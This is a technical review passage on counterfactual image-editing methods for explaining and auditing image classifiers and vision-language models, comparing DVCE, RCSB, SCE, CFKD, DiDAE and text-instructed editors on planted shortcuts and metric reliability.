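A DVCE picture is meant to show what the examined classifier responds to, but it also depends on a second, robust network. Augustin and colleagues defend the projection as a way of removing noise from the gradient. Every direction in the cone raises the examined classifier's score, but not necessarily the robust network's. Cones of 15° or less often produced no visible features of the target class, and the researchers kept to 30° because a wider cone would stray further from the classifier they wanted to explain. They also tried three different robust networks and found that the pictures varied about as much between networks as between random starts.

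Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) question this in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. They measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images, and it exceeded 60° in 97.7% of cases. This is expected, because an image of this size has 196,608 pixel values, and two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. DVCE therefore almost always follows a direction on the edge of the cone. Farid and colleagues then removed the examined classifier and guided the edits with the robust one alone. In the examples they show, the resulting images hardly differed from DVCE's.

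Most of the visible change probably comes from $w$, even though $u$ is closer to $v$, because following $v$ alone leaves a photograph looking almost the same. Trying three robust networks doesn't settle the matter either, because all three were trained on ImageNet and had similar protection against attacks, so they may have produced the same features.

Väth and colleagues provide figures. They edited 50 photographs from each of six classes, with and without the cone, and asked other classifiers what the results showed. One of the networks steering the edits was untrained, with random weights. The last two columns average the verdicts of the other trained classifiers:

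| Classifier under examination | Flip rate | Flip rate without cone | Others see target class | Others see it without cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 40% | 8% |
| Swin Transformer | 90% | 71% | 45% | 12% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 38% | 7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |

Without the cone, the search still flips most predictions, but other classifiers seldom recognise the target class. Väth and colleagues conclude that the cone is what separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples. The bottom row suggests a less favourable interpretation. Other classifiers recognised the target class in about a fifth of the images generated for an untrained network, which has no information about any class, and almost all of that recognition disappeared when the cone was removed. The robust classifier must have produced those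 features by itself, and it may also account for much of the agreement in the rows above.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any picture that the examined classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the untrained network's pictures. For a trained classifier, each remaining picture shows features that the robust network associates with the target class and that, at least in combination, lead the examined classifier to predict that class. The pictures might never show a shortcut that only the examined classifier uses.

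The clean-image estimate mattered too. Without it, the flip rate fell to 37% for ConvNeXt and 35% for the Swin Transformer, but only to 91% for AlexNet, a much older and simpler network. The rate did not change for the robust network, which had been trained on noisy images.

### Searching without a second classifier

Farid and colleagues' own method, LDCE, uses no robust classifier. Its diffusion model can generate a requested class and works on a compressed code of the image. The difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the class name, $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$, indicates how the diffusion model itself would change the image. At each location in the code, LDCE sets the examined classifier's gradient to zero if the angle between it and this difference exceeds a threshold, usually 45° or 50° on ImageNet. Only the examined classifier's remaining gradient then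 pushes the image towards the target class.

On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, this filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. The filter could also hide shortcuts. If a classifier used a watermark as evidence for "horse" and the diffusion model did not, the filter might remove the gradient where the watermark would appear.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), from the same group as DVCE, also drops the robust classifier. It uses Stable Diffusion and begins by changing the class name in a caption, such as replacing "dog" with "cat" in the description of a beach scene. It then adjusts the starting noise and the prompt to raise the examined classifier's probability for the new class, while penalizing changes to the background. In a user study, participants preferred DiG-IN's images in 59.5% of comparisons with DVCE and DVCE's in 18.1%. But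 Stable Diffusion draws the first version of the cat before the classifier has any influence, so it is still unclear whether the cat's features come from the classifier or from Stable Diffusion.

### Flowers without a bee

DVCE nevertheless produced a good hypothesis, that ImageNet classifiers treat flowers as evidence for a bee. Few auditors would have put flowers on a list of attributes to test. When Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues used DVCE to edit photographs towards "bee", it added flowers but no bee, and the classifiers' confidence in "bee" rose. Training photographs of bees often contain flowers, which usually take up much more of the picture than the insect, so a network could reduce its training error by relying on them.

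In an article for Machine Learning for Science, the researchers conclude that the classifier has learned to predict "bee" when only flowers are present. This is true of the edited pictures but may not be true of flowers in general, because the search kept changing these particular flowers until the "bee" score rose. The robust classifier also associated flowers with bees, so it may have added the flowers to the other classifiers' pictures.

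A similar hint led to the discovery of mislabelled training images. Edits towards "tiger cat", a kind of striped domestic cat, gave animals the face of a tiger. The training images for "tiger cat" turned out to include tigers, which have their own class. Anyone can verify this by looking through the images, without relying on the cone projection.

The natural follow-up to the bee example is to show classifiers real photographs that contain the suspected feature but not the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for other classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They broke a robust network's internal features into components that vary within each class, and a person spent about 45 seconds per class looking for components that showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. The researchers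 then searched nine million photographs for examples. Four classifiers, three of them ordinary, labelled bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird" and graffiti without trains as "freight car".

The researchers used no generator, but they kept only photographs that the classifiers got wrong, so these photographs do not show how often a bird feeder causes the mistake.

For bees, the evidence is indirect. Neuhaus and colleagues describe flowers as a spurious feature that bees and hummingbirds share. Many of the photographs that the classifiers wrongly labelled "hummingbird" showed red flowers. The classifiers also gave this label to real bees on a bird feeder, which has parts that imitate flowers. A flower may therefore raise both the "bee" and "hummingbird" scores, and the label would depend on which rises more. A direct test of the bee hypothesis would compare "bee" scores with and without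 flowers across many photographs that contain no bees.

Farid and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and searched for edits that would correct the label. One edit gave a young bald eagle the white head of an adult, which suggested that the classifier fails on eagles whose heads are still dark. Others suggested that it mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. They then tested the classifier on 50 internet photographs of each kind, and it misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. These rates confirm that the failures are common, but without matching photographs of adult eagles, they don't isolate the effect of the white head, since young eagles differ in other ways.

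DiG-IN searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, one of them based on CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. The search produced stone bridges that the CLIP classifier labelled "steel arch bridge". The same classifier made this mistake on 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts. Nobody had selected those photographs to provoke the mistake, so 14% is a fairer estimate of how often it occurs than a count of hand-picked failures would be.

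### RCSB edits only inside a chosen region

Unconstrained edits to ImageNet photographs are often scattered. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, show an earlier method turning a jay into a bulbul, another bird. It altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so a viewer can't tell which change mattered. Their method, RCSB, fixes a region before the search begins. If the mask $R$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the program draws an edited image from

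$$p\big(x' \mid \hat y(x') = y',\; (1-R) \odot x' = (1-R) \odot x\big).$$

The last condition keeps every pixel outside the region as it was.

The generator is a network trained to fill holes in pictures. It starts with noise only in the hole, rather than across the whole picture as an ordinary diffusion model does, so the surroundings are clean in every image the classifier receives. At each step the program estimates the finished picture, passes it to the classifier and uses the gradient to steer the filling. To prevent sudden jumps, it smooths the gradient over successive steps and divides it by the first gradient's length. It can also begin partway, with some of the original content still showing through the noise, which makes the edit subtler.

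The researchers chose a generator trained only on ImageNet, because Stable Diffusion was trained on some five billion images and might add features that were absent from the classifier's training data. They did not train a robust classifier or a text model for this.

A user can draw the region by hand or name an object for a segmentation model to outline. By default, the program chooses the region using Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the original prediction. The program adds up these scores within small squares and selects the highest-scoring squares until they cover a set share of the image.

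One test asks for zebras to become sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses, and the reverse. The classifier is a ResNet-50. Similarity, which is at most 1, compares the two images' features in a separate network:

| Method | Flip rate | COUT | Similarity | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| RCSB, 30% of the image | 99.7% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 13.0 | 20.4 |
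| DVCE | 57.8% | −0.21 | 0.62 | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| LDCE, class labels | 88.0% | −0.06 | 0.78 | 84.2 | 107.2 |
| LDCE, text | 81.0% | −0.21 | 0.71 | 82.4 | 107.2 |
| ACE, absolute differences | 47.0% | −0.45 | 0.92 | 84.5 | 122.7 |
| ACE, squared differences | 81.0% | −0.25 | 0.90 | 67.7 | 98.4 |

Sobieski and colleagues took the ACE and LDCE figures from Farid and colleagues, but ran DVCE themselves because they could not fully reproduce its original evaluation. DVCE's low flip rate seems specific to this pair of classes, since in the same test it flipped 99.0% of images between cheetah and cougar and 98.5% between two breeds of cat.

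RCSB's lead is large, but a method allowed to edit only a tenth of the image is bound to produce realistic results. The FID even improved from 9.5 to 6.7 when the researchers replaced the selected regions with random ones and kept the other settings the same. They explain that a random region often misses the pixels that matter, so the method leaves much of the region unchanged.

### Whether a region identifies a cause

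Sobieski and colleagues argue that RCSB allows causal inference about a classifier's reasoning. They are partly right, because the classifier is a fixed function and nothing outside the edited region has changed, so something inside it must have caused the prediction to flip. The same is true of ACE's finished pictures, which match the original outside a mask. RCSB's advantage is that the analyst can choose the region beforehand and so test the bird's head and body separately.

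A region can still contain several attributes. Replacing the jay's head may change its beak, crest and colour together, and the flip doesn't show which change was responsible. When the researchers used a segmentation model to outline the whole animal, RCSB flipped the label for 98.9% of the zebra and sorrel images. This shows only that something about the animal affects the label. Testing whether the stripes were responsible would require changing them while leaving the mane and outline alone.

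The region whose edit flips the label is also not necessarily the one that led to the original label. One photograph shows both a volcano and a seashore, and the classifier labels it "volcano". RCSB edited only the shore, making the water a lighter blue and adding stone-like shapes, and the label became "seashore". The edit shows what can outweigh the volcano but provides little evidence about why the classifier originally chose "volcano".

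In another test, the researchers paired photographs at random with irregular masks covering 10–20% of the image. With otherwise equal settings, these did nearly as well as regions chosen for their importance to the classifier:

| Classes | Flip rate, selected region (20%) | Flip rate, random region (10–20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 97.4% | 87.6% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 99.9% | 96.6% |
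| Egyptian and Persian cat | 100.0% | 96.9% |

The researchers also compared 11 ways of selecting the region on zebras and sorrels. The well-known methods Occlusion, GradCAM and LIME gave flip rates of 86.0%, 87.1% and 88.4%, about the same as random masks, so a successful flip is weak evidence that the selected region mattered more to the classifier than a random one.

Sobieski and colleagues present the random masks as proof of the method's versatility. They do not claim that most photographs have many separate regions that could each flip the label. The results don't establish this, because the masks may overlap the animal and the flip rates don't show how often two masks with no pixels in common flip the same photograph. Running several non-overlapping masks on each image, some of them entirely on the background, would test it.

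For single photographs, editing hand-drawn regions gives more direct evidence. Editing only a cat's paws changed the label to "tiger", and so did editing only its snout. An analyst who saw just one of these edits might have attributed the change to that body part alone. But both edits added a tiger's colouring, so the classifier may have responded to the same attribute in both places.

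## Whether search finds a planted shortcut

The idea that ImageNet classifiers treat flowers as evidence for a bee is still a hypothesis, partly because nobody knows which features those classifiers use. For a stricter test with a known answer, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the classifier has learned it, and check whether a search's edits expose it. Bender and colleagues ran this test on DiME, ACE, FastDiME and their own method, and found that a method with a high flip rate can still fail to expose the shortcut.

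### Three planted shortcuts

The first set consists of CelebA faces with a copyright tag added to the bottom right corner so that the tag correlates with smiling. The second set, Square, consists of synthetic pictures of a small square on a plain background. The correct class depends only on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the training pictures background brightness also predicts the class. Background brightness is easier to learn because the background covers far more pixels than the square and never moves.

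The third set comes from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases. Bender and colleagues chose a subset in which every malignant sample came from one hospital and every benign sample from another. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's are more purple.

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* confirmed that classifiers learn these shortcuts from close variants of the sets, where the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images. On test images where it matched half the time, accuracy fell to 51.1% for Square, 51.3% for the tagged faces and 55.3% for tissue, barely better than guessing. In the worst of the four combinations of class and shortcut, accuracy was 1.8%, 7.3% and 9.2%, respectively. Researchers call such a classifier a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do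 arithmetic but was responding to other cues.

### Measuring more than the flip

Three measures go beyond the flip rate. The **non-adversarial rate** tests for flips that depend on accidents of one network's weights. It is the share of flips that carry over to a distilled copy, a second network trained from different starting weights to imitate the classifier's outputs:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}.$$

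The **dominant rate** concerns which feature the edit changed:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is the rate at which the classifier follows its dominant feature over the competing one, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the rate at which the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If the classifier follows the background on 96% of pictures where background and square disagree, and 72% of the counterfactuals mainly change the background, the dominant rate is 72/96 = 75%. It exceeds 100% when the counterfactuals change the dominant feature more often than the classifier follows it.

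The **gain** measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated user, in practice another network trained on data without the shortcut, looks at each counterfactual and judges whether it really belongs to the new class. If an edit has only added a tag to a serious face, the program puts the picture into the training set with its original label, "not smiling". After retraining, the researchers test the classifier on images without the planted correlation:

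$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{before}}}.$$

The gain is the share of the original errors that retraining removed. For example, a rise in accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% is a gain of 88.8%. A negative gain means the classifier got worse.

### High flip rates and small gains

These are the results for a ResNet-18, a fairly small and standard image classifier. SCE is the researchers' own method. All figures are percentages.

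| Task | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| Tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| Tag | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| Tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Square | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| Square | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
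| Square | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| Tissue | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

On the tagged faces, DiME flipped 88.5% of the predictions, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy, so the predictions of both networks flipped on about 11% of all the faces. Retraining on DiME's pictures removed 3.0% of the errors. ACE flipped far fewer predictions, but retraining on its pictures removed more than ten times as many errors.

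On the tissue images, DiME had the highest flip rate of the four methods, but its edits almost never changed the feature the classifier mostly used, and retraining on them made the classifier slightly worse. SCE had the lowest flip rate and the largest gain from retraining.

The usual benchmark would have shown little sign of this, because DiME flipped every prediction on a smile classifier trained without the tag, and 91.0% of its flips carried over.

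Square shows how a preference for small edits can hide a shortcut. ACE penalises every changed pixel, and the background fills most of the picture, so ACE found a flip for only 3.4% of the images. DiME found more, but its dominant rate was zero. Someone who studied DiME's successful edits would have seen no sign that the classifier used the background, and might have concluded that it judged the square, as intended.

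A high dominant rate isn't enough either, as DiME's 74.7% on the tag task shows. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper with some of the same authors, explains the comparison used in a revised version of the measure. An edit counts if it moves the dominant feature at least as far as the other one, however little either moves, so making the tag imperceptibly fainter counts as much as removing it.

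### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the shape of the classifier's output, which has flat regions where the gradient gives no direction and small dips where a search gets stuck. Their Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) adds three mechanisms to ACE.

The first is a smoothed surrogate. The program distils the classifier $f$ into a network $\hat f$, training it on attacked images, blends of two images and softened labels, so that its output changes more gradually. The search then follows the surrogate's gradient through ACE's denoising filter $F$:

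$$z \leftarrow z - \gamma\, \nabla_z \hat f(F(z)).$$

Here $z$ is the current edit, $\gamma$ is the step size and the output is high for the original class. The surrogate guides the search, but the search stops only when the original classifier $f$ changes its prediction.

The second mechanism is sparsity at every step. SCE restores most of the original picture after each step, whereas ACE does so only once, at the end. This limits SCE's whole search to edits that change little.

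Finally, SCE uses locks to find a second counterfactual by barring the search from repeating the first change. If the first edit removed a man's bow tie, the next has to keep the bow tie and might remove his hat instead. Most images allow only one or two distinct counterfactuals. The second shows what else can flip the classifier's prediction when the first change is barred, but this may be a feature that the classifier seldom uses.

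The researchers removed one part at a time, on Square only, to see what each contributes. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine between the changes made by two counterfactuals of the same image, so it is near 0 when both make the same change.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
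| No locks | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 7.4 | 89.9 |
| No sparsity | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| No smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |

Without smoothing, SCE flipped 2.0% of the images, about as few as ACE, so smoothing probably accounts for most of SCE's lead on this task. The locks greatly increased diversity but hardly affected the gain. Square has only one shortcut, so the locks might matter more for a classifier with several.

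SCE's lead was smaller in other tests. When the researchers replaced the ResNet-18 with a vision transformer on the tag task, 63.9% of SCE's flips carried over and its gain was 30.9%, compared with ACE's 16.0%. On ordinary smiles, SCE flipped 81.0% of predictions, the lowest rate of the four methods.

The same researchers designed SCE and the measures, and the two match closely. The locks target the diversity score, and the repeated restoration targets a sparsity score. SCE also searches with the gradient of one distilled copy, and the non-adversarial rate tests the result on another with different weights. The similarity between the copies still gives SCE an advantage unrelated to whether a person could learn from its pictures.

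A more basic weakness, which the 2026 paper acknowledges, is that a pattern that fools every network trained on the same data will carry over to the copy even if it means nothing to a person. The researchers picked 16 faces at random and printed every attempt by every method to change a hair-colour classifier's prediction. SCE flipped the prediction reliably, but often by painting masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. In the same experiment, 96.5% of its flips carried over to the copy.

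This casts doubt on one of SCE's original prominent examples. Bender and colleagues presented two SCE edits of a smiling face as evidence of two influences on the classifier. One edit covered the smile with heavy makeup, and the other outlined the face in black. These edits may instead be patterns of this kind.

### Retraining with counterfactuals

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) develops the repair step into a separate method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Suppose a training set for blond hair contains very few blond men. When SCE edits a picture of a blond woman to make the classifier call her "not blond", it may make her look like a man and leave her hair unchanged. A teacher, either a person or a network, checks the edited picture. If the hair is still blond, the program adds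 the picture to the training set with the label "blond", which gives the classifier another example of a blond man. If the edit darkened the hair, the program discards the picture.

The user also needs to know when to stop. Ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so accuracy on them is weak evidence that the classifier has abandoned it. The researchers instead track the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class, which should rise as the classifier stops relying on the shortcut.

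Using 1,000 images per task, CFKD raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.1% to 94.5% on Square, from 51.3% to 79.6% on the tagged faces and from 55.3% to 78.7% on tissue. The best other method overall, RR-ClArC, penalises a classifier for responding to a known shortcut. It reached 78.6%, 68.7% and 81.3% on the same three tasks. CFKD also worked when the shortcut matched the class in every training image, because it can create the missing combinations of shortcut and class.

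In the comparison, the rival methods had the advantage of correct labels for the shortcut, while CFKD had a teacher network trained on data without the planted correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier, so the practical case for CFKD depends on human teachers. The researchers tested one human teacher on Square, with a weaker correlation, and the classifier improved. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgement and not just from more pictures.

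The reproducibility study, by two of CFKD's developers, compared five repair methods on nine data sets. CFKD had the best average accuracy on six. On one version of the tissue images, in which the hospital was uninformative for one class, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced sample raised average accuracy on those images to 81.8%.

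Five of the study's nine CFKD results match those in the original paper to the decimal, so they don't count as a second confirmation. The program made four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, so a human teacher would have to make 4,000 judgements.

### How far the gains vary

A faster generator has since entered the comparison. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced DiDAE, and the later 2026 paper extended it. DiDAE uses a large pretrained network, such as CLIP, to turn an image into a list of features $z$. A "dictionary" supplies directions $v_k$ in this feature space, each ideally standing for one concept. To edit concept $k$, the program changes its coefficient from $c_k$ to $c_k'$,

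$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\, v_k,$$

and a diffusion model draws the picture that corresponds to $z'$. In the later version, $c_k'$ is the highest or lowest value found in real images, whichever pushes the classifier towards the other class.

DiDAE needs no gradient search, so it made 47.8 counterfactuals a second on Square, compared with about 0.02 for SCE. Its gain was lower than SCE's on Square (77.0% against 90.6%) but higher for hair colour (35.5% against 23.4%) and tissue (35.0% against 22.2%). The tissue result is less certain because DiDAE's gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE was run only once.

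These papers repeat the Square test with the older methods, and their results differ widely. The gains below for Bender, Delzer and colleagues are calculated from the accuracies before and after retraining.

| Gain on Square | DiME | ACE | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | 9.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Bender, Delzer and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Bender and Morik | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 88.8 |
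| *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* | 69.1 | 38.8 | 66.3 | 90.6 |

SCE's result is stable, but DiME's goes from useless to fairly good. In the last row, DiME produced a flip that carried over for only 8.0% of the images, yet it removed 69.1% of the errors. On a data set this simple, a few informative pictures may be enough to repair the classifier. The gain therefore doesn't show how many of a method's pictures are informative. Its developers call the gain coarse and dependent on the teacher.

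It also doesn't show whether a person would discover the shortcut, because the teacher only has to recognise a smile, not notice the tag or say that the classifier uses it.

DiME's gain on tissue barely changed between the first and last papers, from −3.8% to −3.9%. But its score for changing the dominant feature rose from 2.1% to 43.6%, and ACE's rose from 12.8% to 93.9%. The later formula also penalises ratios above 1, but that can only lower a score, so the increases must come from something else, such as new runs or the different network used to read the features from the images. The finding that DiME hardly ever changed the hospital's colouring is therefore much less secure than the finding that its pictures didn't help.

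### When nobody knows what to look for

Every teacher in these experiments knew which feature should decide the class, and the researchers knew the shortcut. In 2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested older explanation methods that highlight pixels, score concepts or list influential training images. These methods were poor at revealing a planted signal that the user did not know about in advance, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. The pixel methods could also highlight a signal that the classifier did not use.

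The reproducibility study had similar trouble with SpRAy, which groups images by the pixels that mattered to the classifier. SpRAy separated light from dark backgrounds on Square almost perfectly. On the hair-colour task, it never recovered gender, the planted shortcut, and often grouped the faces by background colour instead. On tissue, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear only in healthy samples. The background colour and the black bar may be real shortcuts that nobody planted, but the study had no labels to check this. According to the study, even the successful groupings took extensive tuning, and someone without prior knowledge of the shortcut probably could not have reproduced them.

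DiDAE offers another way to look for unknown shortcuts. It first approximates the classifier's score as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, then edits images along each direction. It counts a flip only if the actual classifier changes its prediction on the edited image and the intended concept changes the right way. Because DiDAE fixes each direction before editing, its counts are more like an audit's flip rates than the results of separate searches.

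In one test, the researchers planted a water jet as a shortcut for telling fireboats from lifeboats. The water jet ranked first, with 92 confirmed flips. Another direction looked nearly as important in the approximation, which predicted 309 flips for it and 444 for the water jet, but only four of its flips were confirmed. The test was easier than a real investigation would be, because the researchers had used the same dictionary direction to select the training images and so knew that the dictionary contained the answer.

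The confirmed flips can still omit an attribute that matters. DiDAE's hair-colour classifier relied on both hair and sex, so changing only one left the other as evidence for the original class, and the prediction flipped about half the time.

The method ranked rail tracks and graffiti among the strongest influences on a classifier of freight and passenger cars trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found the graffiti, but the tracks were a new finding. Retraining the classifier to rely less on the tracks raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. The edits used to identify the tracks often recomposed the whole scene instead of adding or removing rails, so the tracks may not be the only thing that changed the classifier's predictions.

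## Text-instructed edits and control edits

An auditor can test whether rail tracks influence a classifier of freight and passenger cars by removing the tracks from many photographs, leaving the rest of each scene unchanged, and comparing the classifier's outputs before and after. Doing this with a GAN requires a generator trained on similar pictures and a direction in its latent space that corresponds to tracks. An instruction-following editor such as FLUX.1 Kontext or Qwen-Image-Edit needs only a photograph and a sentence like "remove the rail tracks", so auditors can now edit real photographs of almost anything.

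### From captions to instructions

In *LANCE* (2023), an early system, a language model changes one part of a test photograph's caption, for example from "a dog on grass" to "a dog on snow", and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. The classifier then labels the edited photograph. LANCE is a stress test, so it looks for edits that make the classifier fail, whereas an audit also needs the edits that leave the prediction unchanged.

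Several newer systems test vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Such a model can be treated as a classifier if it always gets the same question, such as "Is there a polyp?", and chooses from fixed answers. If the auditor can read the probabilities of the answers, they serve as a score; otherwise the auditor can see only whether an edit changes the answer.

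Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, choose the attribute to edit from the model's own explanation of its answer. The model first answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. A language model picks out the visual evidence in the explanation and writes an instruction to change it, which an image editor carries out. The model then answers the same question about the edited picture, and another language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit that picture. In one example, the model identifies a racket and cites its strings in the explanation. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, but the model gives the same answer and still mentions strings.

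The 2025 version tested 120 pictures and had no automatic check on where the edits fell. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, added one and extended the test to 300 pictures. Their program finds the target object, outlines it and widens the outline slightly to get a mask $M$. It then aligns the two pictures and marks each pixel as changed, $\Delta(p) = 1$, if its colour or the local structure differs enough. Two shares decide whether the edit passes:

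$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \Delta(p) > 0.10, \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|\overline{M}|} \sum_{p \notin M} \Delta(p) < 0.30,$$

where $\overline{M}$ is the rest of the picture. A failed edit gets one more try, which rescues about a fifth of the failures, and the program drops the others.

These thresholds are loose. If the target fills 5% of the picture, an edit can pass after changing 0.5% of the picture inside the mask and almost 28.5% outside it. The formula also doesn't distinguish a car painted the requested blue from one painted green. Even so, on 128 edits, the check agreed with one human annotator about validity in 89.8% of cases and with another in 95.3%, while the annotators agreed with each other in 86.7%.

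Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of six models, gave an answer and an explanation that both fitted the edited picture 60% of the time. The other five did so 44% to 57% of the time. These rates don't measure attribute effects, because each picture has its own question and edit, and an unchanged answer may be correct if other evidence still supports it. An auditor could still take hypotheses from the explanations and test one attribute on every picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives some guidance on which explanations to use. In eight open models, explanations written after the answer were better than reasoning written before it at mentioning the objects whose removal substantially changed the answer's probabilities.

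### What a text instruction changes

Text-instructed edits have the same entanglement problem as the edits in the GAN audits. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* that the instruction "add glasses" can subtly alter a person's hair and skin, and that removing a sign can shift the lighting of the whole scene. They trained an editor to avoid such side effects, using a vision-language model to list missing and unrequested changes. On 600 examples, pixel change outside the target fell by only 8.4%.

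The result of a text edit can also depend on how the original photograph is described. *Causal-Adapter* compares edits of the same photograph of a man that start from different descriptions of it. The edit "old" gave him glasses with one description but not with another. An auditor who tried only one wording might attribute the effect of glasses to age.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, call the spread of an edit into other regions "edits leakage". They test models that assign a class to every pixel, so even small changes around an object can spoil the measurement. Their pipeline confines edits with a mask, discards poor pictures automatically and uses a separate segmentation model to exclude damaged regions. If that separate model shares a weakness with the models under test, it could mark their real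 failures as damage.

### Subtracting the effect of editing

Even if every edit is perfectly localised, the classifier might respond to traces of the editor, such as smoother texture, rather than to the attribute. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an apparent effect any edit would produce.

Lee and colleagues' models judge whether a picture is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home" and give reasons. GPT-5 turns the reasons into an instruction that weakens the cited evidence, and Qwen-Image-Edit makes the change. They define sensitivity as the share of pictures for which the edit makes the model's original answer less probable, by any amount. They repeat the measurement with random edits, made without showing the editor the message or the reasons, and with irrelevant edits, which are visible but meant not to affect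 persuasiveness.

| Model | Cited evidence | Random edit | Irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions | 66.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no extra training | 82.1% | 52.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 3, no extra training | 63.5% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| Phi-3.5, rewarded for correct answers | 53.8% | 16.3% | 46.4% |

The controls average near 50% because this measure counts only the direction of a change, and an edit that shifts the probability up or down at random will lower it about half the time. A sensitivity of 66.7% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. It is 17.6 percentage points above the rate for irrelevant edits and 20.6 points above the rate for random ones.

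The subtraction assumes that the control edits disturb the model as much as the cited edits do, apart from the evidence itself. Lee and colleagues' controls could differ from the cited edits in size and place, so this may not hold. The result is also not the share of pictures on which the evidence mattered. Let $q$ be that share, and suppose that the cited edit always lowers the probability on those pictures and acts like a control edit on the rest. If $c$ is the control rate, the measured sensitivity is

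$$s = q + (1 - q)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}.$$

With the irrelevant edits as the control, $q = 0.176 / 0.509$, or about 35%, and with the random edits it is 38%. Neither figure measures how large the effects were.

The averages also don't show how much the two controls can differ. For the version of Phi-3.5 in the table, random edits lowered the answer's probability on only 16.3% of pictures, so they seem to have consistently raised it. The model's corrected sensitivity is 37.5 points with random edits as the control and 7.4 with the other control, so an auditor who ran only the random edits would have reported a strong effect.

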